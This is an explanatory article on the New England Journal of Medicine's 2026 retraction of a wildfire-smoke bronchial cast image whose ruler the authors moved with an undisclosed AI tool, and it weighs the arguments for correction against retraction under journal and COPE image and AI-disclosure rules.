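# The New England Journal of Medicine's 2026 retraction of an AI-altered patient image

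## What was published and why it was withdrawn

On 18 April 2026, the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) published a photograph of black, branching plugs that doctors in Beijing had removed from the airways of an 87-year-old man. He had breathed smoke from a forest fire for several hours. A tape ruler across the top of the picture showed the plugs' size. The journal retracted the item on 29 April because its two authors had used an artificial intelligence (AI) tool to move the ruler and had not disclosed the change.

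When a journal retracts an item, it formally tells readers to stop relying on it. The item normally stays visible but is marked as retracted. A correction is a milder step, in which the journal fixes an error and the item remains valid.

The authors were Yuling Wang, of Daxing Teaching Hospital, and Xiangdong Mu, of Beijing Tsinghua Changgung Hospital. Most of what outsiders know about the affair comes from their retraction notice, Mu's answers to questions and a handful of news reports. The most detailed news report on the retraction itself is *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026), by Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn scientific papers.

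### The patient

The retracted paper, *Bronchial Casts from Inhalation of Forest-Fire Smoke* (Wang and Mu, 2026), described a single case. Galvin, a physician, retold the case, including most of its measurements, in *Cast Off*, a column for The Rockaway Times, a local newspaper in New York.

The man arrived at the emergency department short of breath. He was taking 29 breaths a minute, while Galvin gives 12 to 14 as normal. His blood oxygen saturation was 85%, compared with a normal range of 95% to 98%. The doctors heard crackles across his lungs through a stethoscope, and a chest X-ray showed widespread haziness. Both findings are common in pneumonia. The doctors found no burns on his skin and no heat damage in his upper airway, which suggested that smoke rather than fire had caused his symptoms.

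His breathing got worse, so the doctors put a tube into his windpipe and connected him to a ventilator, a machine that pushes air into the lungs. The pressure in his airways was high and the doctors still had difficulty ventilating him, as one would expect if something solid were in the way. They passed a bronchoscope, a flexible tube with a camera, into his airways and saw black casts covering the carina, the point where the windpipe splits in two, and extending into the main airway of each lung.

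A bronchial cast is a plug of mucus, blood or other material that has filled an airway and taken its shape, so a large one looks like a small tree once it is out. Casts are thick and rubbery and can block breathing badly enough to kill, according to Gizmodo's *Black Gunk Found in Man’s Lungs Exposes an Even Darker Side* (2026). Some patients cough them up, but severe cases need immediate treatment. Doctors also call the condition plastic bronchitis. It often begins with a fault in the lymphatic system, which drains fluid from the body's tissues, and in those cases the casts are usually white, tan or beige, according to Upworthy's *Struggling to breathe, 87-year-old rushed to ER after hours of wildfire smoke* (2026). Wang and Mu attributed this man's casts to particles in the smoke, which would explain their black color.

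The doctors removed several casts with a cryoprobe, a thin instrument whose tip gets cold enough to freeze wet material onto it. The doctor touches the tip to the cast, waits for the two to stick, and pulls them out together. This is useful for soft material that forceps might tear.

Three days after the removal, the man no longer needed the breathing tube. The doctors also treated him for pneumonia, which they thought explained the haze on the X-ray. He went home after a week in hospital, and at a check two weeks later he was breathing normally.

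A cast is material lodged inside the airway, so taking it out removes no part of the lung. Some later coverage got this wrong. Tangermann wrote in *New England Journal of Medicine Retracts Paper Because Photo of Patient’s Insides*, for the technology site Futurism, that the doctors had removed "bronchial tissues".

### Images in Clinical Medicine

The item ran in Images in Clinical Medicine, an NEJM section that publishes single clinical pictures, each with a short title and legend. Retraction Watch's *How a plagiarized eye image in the NEJM was discovered* (2019) called the section "prime real estate" for physicians with a compelling picture to share.

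The journal had earlier retracted another picture from the same section, Images in Clinical Medicine. On 5 December 2019, two eye specialists in Chandigarh, India, published a picture of a bleeding retina, which they said belonged to a 24-year-old man who had been hit in the eye by a tennis ball. An eye specialist in Michigan recognised the picture, which had already appeared elsewhere. Science Chronicle (2020) explained that a bad picture does more damage in this section than in an ordinary research paper because the single picture is the whole contribution. A research paper may have many figures, and if one is wrong through an honest mistake, the authors can replace it without losing the main conclusion.

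The point holds a little less firmly for the Beijing photograph. Nobody has suggested that the patient was invented, and the doctors' account of what they saw through the bronchoscope does not depend on where the ruler lay. But the journal's readers had no medical records to consult, only a photograph and a few paragraphs, and the ruler in the photograph showed them the size of the casts.

The journal had asked for roughly this kind of image. The New England Journal of Medicine's *Call for Submissions* invited entries for a second annual Climate Change and Health theme, to appear in April 2026 for "Earth Month". The editors wanted "striking, high-quality clinical images", and their first example was chest imaging of lung injury from wildfires. Doctors had until 5 January 2026 to submit. The editors did not mention image editing in the call, and they referred authors to the section's standard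 submission process. Gizmodo reported that the Beijing case appeared in the resulting series.

### From publication to retraction

The general press picked up the story within days of 18 April. The New York Post covered it on 21 April, and Gizmodo used the case the same week to discuss the less obvious harms of a warming climate. MedPage Today, a news service for doctors, also reported it. On 27 April, Upworthy compared the man's treatment to a science-fiction film. Neither Gizmodo nor Upworthy mentioned anything odd about the ruler.

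Shortly after the item appeared, according to Retraction Watch, a commenter on PubPeer pointed out that the tape in the image seemed to start at 30 or 40 and that its numbers did not run in order. PubPeer is a website where people comment, often anonymously, on published papers. Mu replied on the same page, acknowledged an adjustment to the image, apologised for not disclosing it, and said the journal already had the original images.

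Retraction Watch gives no dates for the comment or the reply. The comment may well have prompted the journal's inquiry, but nobody at the journal has confirmed this in the published reports. Neither NEJM nor Harleen Marwah, the editor the journal lists for the image, immediately responded to Retraction Watch.

In the notice of 29 April, Wang and Mu wrote that they "were unaware of Journal policies on image manipulation" and had altered their submission with an AI tool "to move the ruler to the top of the image". They said they therefore wished to retract the image and case report. The journal added an editor's note reminding authors that they must disclose "any use of AI tools and any changes made to images".

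The authors admitted making one edit to one object and not knowing the rules, but they did not admit changing the casts. They did not name the AI tool in the notice or in the replies that reporters quoted, so outsiders cannot tell whether it shifted existing pixels or generated new ones. They withdrew the text of the case along with the picture, although the edit they described affected only the picture.

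It is also unclear how much of the wording was Wang and Mu's own. They told Tangermann that they had drafted their statement "following the journal’s suggestions". The notice for the eye picture took a similar form. In *Retraction*, a letter to the editor, Jinagal and Dhiman (2020) asked to withdraw their image because it "had been previously published elsewhere". In both cases the authors made the request, but the idea may not have been theirs. The sentence about wishing to retract is therefore weak evidence that Wang and Mu thought retraction was the right remedy.

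News reports have described the edit in two ways. Retraction Watch wrote that the authors had acknowledged using AI "to superimpose the tape ruler", while Gizmodo and Tangermann both quoted the notice, which used the word "move". "Superimpose" suggests adding a ruler to the photograph, perhaps from another source, whereas "move" means that the camera recorded a ruler beside the casts and somebody shifted it afterwards. Mu's own statements, including the one in the Retraction Watch article, all describe a ruler that was in the shot and lay crooked. "Move" is therefore the better word for what the authors admitted, and "superimpose" looks like a reporter's loose paraphrase. The original file would be the best evidence of whether the admission is complete, but the authors declined to send it to Tangermann, saying that the journal already had it.

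### After the retraction

Retraction Watch published its report on 1 May and added Mu's comments the same day. Gizmodo also put a note at the top of its article that day, telling readers of the retraction and adding that neither the journal nor the authors had indicated that the clinical findings were inaccurate. MedPage Today added an editor's note as well. Tangermann's article for Futurism was harsher and treated the episode as part of a flood of shoddy AI-generated work in medical publishing. A deputy editor of The Lancet drew a more practical lesson for authors. Monnerat wrote in *The NEJM Retraction and the Rules of AI in Research* that using AI in a manuscript is not automatically a problem, but that undisclosed or poorly documented use is.

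At least two accounts of the case do not mention the retraction. Upworthy's article appeared two days before it and shows no later note. Galvin's column, which has the most clinical detail, refers readers to the photograph. The column is undated and may have appeared before 29 April, but there is no clearer example of an outlet repeating the case after the journal withdrew it.

Such repetition would be unsurprising, since even researchers often miss retractions. Healio's *Retracted COVID-19 study remains widely cited in medical literature* (2021) reported an analysis by Lee and colleagues of citations to an NEJM article from the first year of the pandemic. They confirmed that 652 other articles cited it, and only 17.6% of those noted that the journal had retracted it. Some authors also used its data in new analyses, in several cases six months or more after the retraction.

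### How rarely the journal retracts

Retractions are uncommon across science. CBS News reported in 2018 that journals retracted about 1,350 papers in 2016, out of 2 million published, or roughly 0.07%. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, told the network that journals issue ten times as many corrections as retractions.

NEJM has retracted few papers since it began publishing in 1812. Retraction Watch's *NEJM paper retracted for “inaccuracies in the analytic database and data analyses”*, an undated post from after the eye-picture case, put the total at 25. Retraction Watch described the April 2026 retraction as the journal's first since 2020. That year, NEJM and The Lancet each withdrew a paper on Covid-19 patients because of doubts about data from Surgisphere, a private company. Science Integrity Digest's *The Surgisphere Founder and the Melba Toast figure* (2020) dates both retractions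 to 4 June.

The journal has often used milder measures than retraction. It corrected an article on diabetic nerve damage about a week after publication, when editors learned that it contained wrong drug doses and lacked some disclosures. It also corrected a 2016 trial of surgery for a neuromuscular disease after the researchers found that they had miscalculated an average drug dose. The first author said the revised figures made the findings stronger. The journal added only a warning for readers to a one-paragraph 1980 letter on opioid addiction that other writers had cited "heavily and uncritically".

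A middle course is retraction and replacement, in which a journal withdraws a flawed item and publishes a repaired version with it. NEJM did this in 2018 with a well-known trial of the Mediterranean diet, first published in 2013 and by then cited 1,759 times. The claims in the new version were softer. "There's no fraud here as far as we can tell," Jeffrey Drazen, then the journal's top editor, told CBS News. A retraction from NEJM is not in itself a finding of misconduct, and the editors alleged none in their note on the Beijing photograph.

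NEJM retracted another paper in June 2026, the 2021 report of a major clinical trial of avacopan, a drug sold by Amgen as Tavneos for a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) lists the notice under 26 June, and Reuters reported it on 29 June in a story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *FDA findings lead to medical journal paper retraction*. According to that story, two academic authors asked for the retraction after an investigation by the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency had found that somebody altered the results for nine patients, and that some researchers knew which patients were getting the drug, although they were not supposed to know. As in April, the authors had not disclosed the changes in the article. The avacopan changes affected the outcomes of a trial that had supported the drug's approval, while Wang and Mu had by their own account changed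 the position of a ruler.

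## The authors' defence and the case for a correction

Mu defended the photograph in a reply on PubPeer and an email to Retraction Watch, and Wang and Mu both defended it in their answers to Tangermann at Futurism. They say they made a small cosmetic edit to a real photograph and did not know they had to declare it. If that is true, the journal could arguably have printed the original photograph with a correction and let the case report stand.

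### What the authors say happened

The authors say they took the photograph while the patient was receiving emergency treatment and, in the rush, laid the ruler down crooked. They later adjusted its angle and position to make the picture neater and easier to read. They say the ruler was real, its scale was accurate, and they changed nothing else in the image. Mu wrote on PubPeer that they had sent NEJM all the original images and the patient's complete medical records. They told Tangermann that they had not fully understood the journal's policies, which they called "our mistake".

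Much of this is plausible. Doctors who are struggling to ventilate an 87-year-old will not stop to straighten a ruler. A crooked ruler also measures about as well as a straight one, so the authors had little to gain scientifically from tidying it. They probably just wanted an attractive picture, which counts for a lot in that section. But the emergency explains only why the ruler was crooked, not why they edited the picture when they were no longer rushed or why they didn't mention the edit when they submitted it.

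The authors' most interesting argument is about the ruler's jumbled numbers. Mu told Retraction Watch that it would have been "very easy" to fix the numbers with AI, and that they chose not to "in order to keep all data authentic and traceable". They made the same point to Tangermann as a sign of good faith. The strongest version of the argument is that people hiding an edit would have removed its obvious trace. Wang and Mu left an error that anyone could find by reading the numbers, and a PubPeer commenter soon found it.

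This argument supports their honesty only if they noticed the numbers before they submitted the picture. If they did, they knowingly sent the journal a ruler with wrong numbers and no explanation, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to keep the data traceable. If they did not, they never chose to leave the numbers alone, and the jumbled numbers show only that they were careless. Mu's description on PubPeer, "an unintended artifact", fits carelessness a little better. Careless people are not usually forgers, so the numbers are still some evidence against an intent to deceive, but they are poor evidence of openness.

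### How the statements differ

The authors described the edit somewhat differently each time. The table compares the three defences, as reporters quoted them, with the retraction notice.

| Statement | What happened to the ruler | What the authors said about AI | Why the numbers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubPeer reply | They straightened it | Nothing in the quoted part | Unintended result of the edit |
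| Mu's email | They "slightly adjusted" its angle and position | They could have used it to fix the numbers | Result of the edit, left alone on purpose |
| Futurism reply | They adjusted its angle and position | They could have used it to fix the numbers; it did not generate the ruler | Result of the edit, left alone on purpose |
| Retraction notice | They moved it to the top of the image | They used an AI tool to move the ruler | No explanation |

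The authors did not say outright in any of the three defences, as quoted, that they had made the edit with AI. On PubPeer, Mu wrote of a "minor image adjustment" and apologised for not disclosing "this image processing step". Retraction Watch left some words out of its quotation, so Mu may have mentioned AI there. In the two later statements, the authors mentioned AI only to say that they could have used it to clean up the numbers and that it had not generated the ruler. The plain admission is in the notice, which they say they drafted following the journal's suggestions. Anyone relying on the quoted PubPeer reply could have thought someone had rotated the ruler by hand in ordinary photo software.

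The edit also sounds larger in the notice than on PubPeer. A ruler can be straightened in place, but moving it to the top of the picture leaves a gap that has to be filled.

Other differences matter less. Mu called the picture a "bronchoscopic image" on PubPeer, although it shows casts outside the body beside a tape. Mu may have meant a photograph taken during the procedure. The authors also told Tangermann that they "did not modify the messy scale numbers at all", while saying that their adjustment had caused the mess. They presumably meant that they had not retouched the numbers afterwards. They were probably writing in a second language, so it would be unfair to make much of such phrases, but language less easily explains why they did not mention AI.

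The authors declined to show Tangermann the original image and referred the question to the journal's editors. That is defensible for doctors handling a patient's images, but the public has only their word for the most important part of the defence.

### The argument for a correction

The first commenter on Retraction Watch's report said the episode felt like "an honest mistake". The commenter wondered whether a corrigendum, a published correction of the authors' own error, would have been "a more proportionate response" if it included the original image.

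There are good reasons for a correction. As Gizmodo noted, neither the journal nor the authors have indicated that the clinical findings are inaccurate. The diagnosis and the man's recovery do not depend on the ruler. If the original file exists, the journal could print it to show the ruler where the camera recorded it. The correction could also include the missing disclosure about the AI tool. NEJM permits authors to use AI in preparing material if they disclose it, Gizmodo reported.

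The retraction deprived doctors of a usable account of a rare, dangerous and treatable injury, although nobody has publicly identified an error in the text.

The argument's weakness is that it relies on things only the editors can confirm. They have not said that the findings are wrong, but they also have not said that they checked them, or whether the original matches the published picture apart from the ruler. The next reader to comment asked how anyone could trust the rest of the image if the authors could use AI to change the scale. A correction that did not answer that question would have left the item in the journal with its reliability in doubt.

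Retraction Watch's *Journal tags ‘impossible’ case report with short erratum* (2026) describes what can happen when a journal is too lenient. Annals of Medicine and Surgery had published a report about a woman who supposedly suffered a ruptured aortic aneurysm three days after giving birth. According to the report, she had consented to publication but died less than two hours after reaching the emergency room. It also gave her a blood pressure of 90/60 while she had no pulse, which is impossible. A reader told the editor that the case looked invented. In an erratum, the journal attributed the consent to her legal representative, corrected the name of an incision and replaced a reference, but did not address the blood pressure or most of the other complaints.

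A credible correction for the Beijing photograph would therefore have needed a new picture and a statement from the editors that they had compared the original file with the published version and found no other change.

No editor or specialist in research integrity appears to have argued publicly for a correction. Monnerat, the Lancet deputy editor who drew lessons from the case, did not say which remedy was right, but rejected the authors' premise that the ruler was separate from the clinical content. Monnerat advised authors to treat scientific images "as evidence, not illustrations", and listed rulers among the objects whose movement "can change interpretation". The ruler was part of the clinical content because the photograph was meant to show how large the casts were.

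### Errors that journals have corrected

Journals retract some papers because the errors are too extensive for a correction. In March 2026, JACC: Advances retracted a study of arterial plaque in 100 people on the keto diet, as Retraction Watch reported in *Widely criticized keto diet study retracted* (2026). The journal's notice described the errors as "too great to be corrected with a corrigendum". By that test, Wang and Mu have a strong case for a correction, because the only error they admit affects one object in one picture.

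NEJM has published much longer corrections. One, to a trial of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces blood loss in heart surgery, ran to 500 words and made many changes to the text and tables. The outcomes did not change and the paper was not retracted, Retraction Watch reported. In another case, researchers found that 59% of patients responded to a lung cancer drug, then lowered the figure to 45% when more data came in. NEJM published the new figure in a letter and left the original paper unaltered. In both cases, though, the authors were revising numbers, and nobody had accused them of hiding an edit.

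A correction from October 2026 comes closer on that point. Tomala and Kłaczyński (2026), in *Correction*, admitted that they had used "automated graphical tools" to generate three figures in a review of quantum technology in heart medicine and had not disclosed it, contrary to their publisher's policy on AI-assisted content. The figures had serious errors. One label read "magnetic loup" instead of "magnetic loop", a drawing of a defect in diamond showed two missing carbon atoms instead of one, and in another figure a magnetic sensor seemed to be producing the field it was meant to detect. The authors redrew all three figures with standard drawing software, an editor approved the correction, and the review remains published.

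On disclosure alone, it is hard to see why those authors should get a correction and Wang and Mu a retraction, but the pictures served different purposes. Tomala and Kłaczyński had drawn diagrams to explain devices, which a physicist could check against a textbook, and the argument of their review did not rest on them. Readers had no independent way to check what the Beijing casts looked like, and the photograph was the main reason for publishing the item.

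The most lenient example is Paediatrics and Child Health, a Canadian journal that added disclaimers to 138 case reports from the past 25 years to say that they were fictional, according to AusDoc's *Medical journal acknowledges 138 case reports were works of fiction*. The cases came from a paediatric surveillance program, which intended them as teaching tools, so the disclaimers are less strange than they seem next to a retraction over a moved ruler. The Canadian Paediatric Society's *Statement from Canadian Paediatric Surveillance Program* conceded that readers had understandably taken the cases for real patients, and denied any intention to mislead. The journal's editor, Joan Robinson, also argued that nearly all the cases concerned well-known conditions, so no one would have cited a single case as evidence. Wang and Mu, by contrast, presented their case as real and unusual.

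Public examples of a journal replacing an altered photograph of a patient with the original are hard to find. The closest is a correction in the Journal of Allergy and Clinical Immunology, which Science Surf's *When a scientific journal is modifying your images* quotes. The publisher's contractor had created duplicated patches in a figure, which could be mistaken for manipulation, while restyling the panel labels for print. The journal printed the original figure, said that the results were unaffected and cleared the authors of responsibility. This worked because the publisher knew exactly who had made the change and how. The reader proposed the same remedy for the Beijing photograph, but in that case the authors had made the change themselves.

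### Retraction and replacement

Journals developed retraction and replacement for papers that have findings worth keeping but too many errors for an ordinary correction. The Lancet used it in January 2015 for a study of heart-attack care in China. The researchers had given one urban area the wrong weight in their calculations, which slightly changed almost every number in the paper. One estimate of aspirin use, for example, rose from 79.3% to 79.7%. The conclusions held, but a list of the changes would have been unreadable.

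NEJM's Mediterranean diet trial had a more basic flaw. The researchers had reported assigning all the participants to their diets at random, but they had not done so for some of them. That flaw affected how far readers could trust the main result, so it was more serious for medicine than a misplaced ruler. Even so, the researchers reanalysed the data and NEJM published a replacement, which it did not do for the Beijing case.

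Casey and Elser (2025), in *Notice of Retraction and Replacement*, explained another replacement, that of their JAMA Neurology study of wildfire smoke and dementia. They had meant to count patients with Parkinson's disease as dementia cases only if they also had a dementia diagnosis. Because of a coding error, they counted people with either diagnosis, including 5,413 who had no recorded dementia.

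The mistake changed the main finding. The original paper had linked each extra microgram of wildfire particles per cubic metre of air, averaged over three years, to 18% higher odds of a dementia diagnosis. The corrected figure was 12%, with an uncertainty range from 2% lower odds to 28% higher, so the association was no longer statistically significant. The authors asked the journal to retract and replace the article, and four of them independently reviewed the new results. The journal provided a copy of the original with the errors highlighted.

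Calling both cases "honest error" hides a real difference. Casey and Elser's error did more damage to their conclusion than anything Wang and Mu have admitted did to theirs, but it was an accident, and they found it themselves while preparing a follow-up study. Wang and Mu made their edit intentionally, though they say they didn't know the rule, and the first public sign of trouble came from a PubPeer commenter.

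In a newer case, Annals of Internal Medicine retracted a trial of Long COVID treatments in October 2026 because the authors had not reported the dosing of metformin, one of the drugs. It published a new version with the dosing the same day, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts, republishes paper on Long COVID treatment trial* (2026). The editor-in-chief called the omission "sloppy" and "inaccurate", and one researcher said the replacement still left questions unanswered. A journal that can retract and replace a whole clinical trial over missing information could presumably do the same for one photograph and a few paragraphs.

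This would have suited the Beijing item better than a plain correction. The altered picture would have carried a retraction mark, so nobody could accuse the journal of playing down the edit, and the case would have stayed available to doctors. But the editors would still have needed to trust that the original file was what the authors say it is. In an extreme case, the journal Medicine retracted a report of a man with his heart in his abdomen, which the author admitted was fake. The authors had been "unable to provide the necessary documentation", according to The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report*, whereas Wang and Mu say they provided their documentation.

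### What retraction costs the authors

The choice between correction and retraction matters to authors because retraction carries a stigma. Estimates from the mid-2010s suggest that researchers who have had a paper retracted receive about 10% fewer citations, and those who made honest errors also see a drop. Other researchers in the same field can lose 5% to 10% of their citations and some funding. These figures describe researchers who depend on citations, and may not apply to two hospital doctors who published a single clinical picture. For Wang and Mu, the immediate consequence was public embarrassment. They had admitted only to moving a ruler, but Tangermann called the episode a "high profile new gaffe".

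Two months later, NEJM also applied the label "retracted" to the avacopan trial, in which somebody had altered patients' results. Pkhakadze (2026) warned in *When Data Integrity Fails* that retractions over data integrity have outsized clinical consequences when they involve influential trials. The position of the ruler in the Beijing image probably would not affect any treatment decision. Someone who sees only the word "retracted" beside an author's name cannot tell the two cases apart.

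Another argument for a correction is that honest authors may keep quiet about their mistakes if they expect disgrace. This argument has some merit in general, but less here, because there is no public evidence that Wang and Mu raised the problem before others did.

The usual reply, and the position of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidelines many journals follow, is that retraction exists to correct the literature and not to punish authors. *Maintaining the integrity of the biomedical research record* holds that journals and researchers are ethically obliged to correct the record quickly and publicly. On this view, editors should ask whether readers can rely on the item, regardless of the authors' embarrassment. Three former editors of JAMA journals noted in *Research misconduct and medical journals* that the definition of misconduct excludes honest error, though they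 also described image manipulation as a form of falsification.

That reply answers the complaint that retraction was too harsh on Wang and Mu. It does not show that retraction was the best way to inform readers, since a replacement would also have corrected the record and given them more information. According to the authors, the editors had what they needed to publish a replacement. The editors have not explained why they didn't. They may have found something troubling in the originals, or they may have decided that an undisclosed AI edit was reason enough to withdraw the item, whatever the originals showed.

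## The journal's case: an undisclosed change is enough

In their short note on the Beijing photograph, NEJM's editors did not explain why an undisclosed edit called for retraction rather than a milder response. The best argument they could make starts from the kind of item they retracted.

An item in Images in Clinical Medicine depends on its picture. Its title can have up to eight words and its legend up to 150, according to SciAgent-Skills' *NEJM Figure Preparation Guide*, a third-party summary, written for AI assistants, of the journal's instructions.

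Readers assume that a clinical photograph shows what was in front of the camera. Wang and Mu changed theirs without telling the journal, so that assumption was false in at least one place, and readers could not tell whether it was false elsewhere. The authors have since vouched for the rest of the picture, but they had already left out something readers needed to know, so a reader may reasonably want better evidence than their word.

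This argument holds even if the authors were honest and everything Mu wrote is true, because readers still cannot confirm it. It also holds regardless of the size of the edit, because if the software edits the image well, a reader who sees only the finished picture cannot tell a small hidden change from a large one.

### The rule against moving anything

Journals had a rule against this kind of edit long before AI tools could make it. In 2004 the Journal of Cell Biology published "What's in a picture? The temptation of image manipulation", by Michael Rossner (then the journal's editor) and Kenneth Yamada. In its *Spotlight*, the UK Research Integrity Office called the article influential and noted that many editors and publishers now have similar standards.

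Rossner and Yamada set out guidelines they wrote for the journal. Authors may not enhance, obscure, move, remove or introduce any specific feature in an image. They may adjust brightness, contrast or colour balance, as long as they treat the whole image alike and hide nothing that was in the original. They may also adjust some tones more than others, but must say so in the legend.

The concern grew out of the journal's move to electronic submissions in December 2001. By the following September, Rossner (2002) had told cell biologists in *Figure manipulation* that the new system had raised a problem with altered digital images.

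Rossner and Yamada were mostly concerned with microscope photographs and images of gels, in which proteins or fragments of DNA show up as dark bands. They considered it misrepresentation to move a band from one part of a gel to another, even at its original size. They also warned against cleaning up a background by copying one patch of the image over another, because what looks like a smudge might be biologically important. They thought inventing a result was worse than making weak data look better, but they considered any breach of the guidelines a form of misconduct, even if it left the interpretation unchanged.

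The ruler edit breaks this rule in several ways. Moving the ruler leaves a gap, which the editor must fill with something the camera did not record there. The ruler also covers whatever the camera recorded at its new position. Moving it by hand in ordinary photo software would have required the same changes, so the breach did not depend on AI.

In the notice, the authors wrote that they had been unaware of policies on "image manipulation", which fits this reading. Monnerat's paraphrase, that they were unaware of the journal's AI policies, makes the offence sound newer than it was.

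A ruler in a photograph shows size because it lay near the object when the camera took the picture. If someone later moves it in the image, readers have to trust that it still shows the right size, and it may not, because things closer to a lens look bigger. One could object that the rule wasn't meant to protect features like a ruler, since scientists routinely add scale bars to microscope pictures after taking them, and SciAgent-Skills advises authors to include one in images of tissue. But a scale bar is openly an addition, calculated from a known magnification. The authors could have left the crooked ruler alone, or added a scale bar and said so in the legend.

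The history of the rule supports the journal less on the question of punishment. According to *Focus on*, a Royal Society of Biology briefing on image manipulation, the Journal of Cell Biology revoked its acceptance of a paper if four editors agreed that the manipulation called the conclusions into question. The editors did not investigate intent. The society advised that editors could ask for the original images or new ones when a change was improper but not an attempt to falsify results. JCI Insight, a medical research journal with almost the same wording in its instructions, tells authors that its staff may request revisions to figures that do not comply.

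By those standards, moving a ruler would probably have led to a request for a better picture. But such remedies are for unpublished manuscripts, where an editor who catches the change can replace the picture before it misleads any reader. NEJM's editors were dealing with a photograph that newspapers had already covered.

### NEJM's rules at the time of submission

The reports give no submission date for the Beijing photograph, but the New England Journal of Medicine's deadline for its climate series suggests that the authors submitted it by 5 January 2026. The relevant rules are therefore those in force around that date, but most available descriptions of NEJM's rules were written after the retraction.

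Tangermann quoted an editorial policy that requires authors to disclose "at submission" any use of "large language models, chatbots, or image creators". *NEJM's AI Policy*, a guide from Manusights, a company that offers manuscript checks, adds that authors must disclose this use in both the cover letter and the submitted work, and describe what the tools produced.

A doctor reading the policy quickly might not realize it applies to straightening a ruler in an image, since "image creators" suggests software that makes a picture from nothing. This slightly supports the authors' claim of ignorance.

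The journal's instructions on figures are clearer. SciAgent-Skills' summary of them, online by 30 April 2026, lists the same five prohibited changes as Rossner and Yamada, including moving a feature. The summary is second-hand and appeared around the time of the retraction, so the instructions may have been different in January. But the authors wrote in their notice that they were unaware of the journal's policy when they edited the picture, which implies that some such policy already existed.

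The Manusights guide also describes a stricter rule in NEJM's instructions on figures, which bars authors from using generative AI to create, alter, add, remove or fabricate visual content within a medical image. The editors may also ask for the original, unprocessed files at any time. If the ban applied when Wang and Mu submitted their photograph, disclosing the edit would not have made the image acceptable.

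It is unclear whether the ban came before or after April 2026. The current version of Manusights' guide mentions the retraction, so it was written afterwards, but it does not date the ban. SciAgent-Skills summarised the same page of instructions without mentioning AI edits. By mid-May, BioRender, which makes software for scientific drawings, had an online policy checker that marked AI images as "restricted" and advised authors to contact the editorial office. That would be strange advice if the company had found a flat ban. NEJM's editors also mentioned only disclosure in their note, although a ban would have been the more obvious rule to cite.

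This evidence weakly suggests that the journal added the ban after the retraction. But a summary can omit a clause, and reporters who quoted the general editorial policies may never have opened the separate instructions on figures. Only a dated copy of those instructions from before the retraction would settle this. Until one turns up, it is safer to say that the authors broke a duty to disclose and, very probably, an older rule against moving things within an image than to say that they broke a ban on generative AI.

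The editors asked authors to declare "any changes", which suggests that some changes are acceptable if declared, but the instructions on figures apparently forbid moving a feature. Presumably the declaration lets an editor spot a forbidden change and ask for the original. If Wang and Mu had included one line about the ruler in their cover letter, NEJM would most likely have published the same case with the original image, in which the ruler was crooked.

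### What COPE's guidelines recommend

Manusights notes that NEJM's editorial policies set no specific penalties for breaking the AI rules, which leaves each case to the editors. COPE's guidelines are the closest thing journals have to a common standard. Their third version came out on 4 September 2025, about seven months before the photograph appeared.

Under COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025), the basic test for retraction is whether an article is so seriously flawed that readers cannot rely on its findings and conclusions. The cause may be misconduct, honest error or what COPE calls "naive mistakes". Wang and Mu's ignorance of the rules therefore matters for their reputation, but it does not protect the item from retraction.

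COPE (2020) already told editors to consider retraction if they had clear evidence that findings were unreliable, and gave image manipulation as an example of the falsification that could make them so. The new version of the guidelines goes further and recommends retracting papers with "any form of misrepresentation", according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. COPE's examples are deception, fraud, identity theft or fictitious authorship, and "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence (AI)".

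Read literally, that is enough to justify the Beijing retraction, because the authors used an AI tool and did not disclose it. But it would also cover a researcher who asks a chatbot to fix the grammar in one paragraph and forgets to mention it, and few editors would retract a sound clinical trial for that. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that the main reason for the update was systematic abuse of peer review, for example by paper mills, which sell fraudulent papers. The other examples on COPE's list also suggest that it was thinking mainly of papers that are not what they appear to be.

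Kristin Inman, who manages ethics at the American Physiological Society, paraphrased the guidelines more narrowly in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*. She wrote that editors need clear evidence that the findings are unreliable or misrepresented, and that undisclosed AI is one way of misrepresenting them. Under that wording, an editor would still have to show which finding the AI edit misrepresented, and the only obvious candidate is the size of the casts.

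Inman also set out when a correction is appropriate and when an expression of concern is, which is a public warning that a journal attaches to an article while serious doubts remain. The table applies the main criteria to the Beijing photograph. The criterion for corrections is in Inman's wording, not COPE's official text.

| Criterion | How it fits this case | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
| Findings are unreliable because of major error or falsification | The authors altered the image, but nobody has shown that a clinical finding is wrong | Correction, unless the original file reveals more |
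| The authors did not disclose the involvement of AI | They admit this | Retraction |
| Editors cannot verify authorship, or have serious concerns about accountability | Two named doctors answered questions and say they supplied their records | Not a reason to retract |
| The error is small, does not affect the conclusions and involves no misconduct | The first two conditions fit the authors' account; the third depends on how one classes the hidden edit | Correction, if the edit was not misconduct |
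| Concerns are credible but editors lack the information to decide | The authors say the editors already had the original images | Expression of concern, but only if the originals left the matter open |

The case for retraction under COPE's guidelines rests mainly on the undisclosed use of an AI tool. If the authors had moved the ruler by hand without disclosing it, the photograph would have misled readers just as much, but the new AI ground would not have applied. The editors would have had to argue that the change amounted to falsification or deception. Under the older rule on images, it makes no difference which tool the authors used.

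The case for a correction depends heavily on how "misconduct" is defined. Rossner and Yamada would have applied the word to any breach of their guidelines. Editors who reserve it for an intent to deceive would hesitate to use it here, because the authors say they did not know the rule.

An expression of concern would have made sense if the editors had faced a long investigation. COPE recommends one when a credible concern will take some time to resolve, such as several months. NEJM took 11 days from publication to retraction. Andrew Grey, a University of Auckland researcher who has exposed many unreliable papers, told Retraction Watch that journals can take many months to publish a notice even after deciding to retract.

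The dates alone do not show how much checking the editors did. NEJM may have acted quickly because they thought the admitted edit was enough to justify retraction and saw no need to examine the rest of the picture, but comparing two versions of one photograph need not take long either.

### Whether non-disclosure makes a finding unreliable

If Wang and Mu had written in the legend that they had moved the ruler with an AI tool, the casts would have looked the same and the numbers would have been just as jumbled. Readers would have known to be careful with the ruler and could have asked to see the original. By not disclosing the edit, Wang and Mu deprived readers of that warning but did not make the diagnosis any less likely to be right.

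The authors' silence could still be evidence of something worse, because authors who hide one change may have hidden others. How much this should worry readers depends on how often it happens. Rossner estimated that roughly 20% of accepted manuscripts contained at least one figure that had to be remade because of inappropriate manipulation. In the vast majority of cases, the authors had acted innocently and could provide an acceptable image once someone explained the problem.

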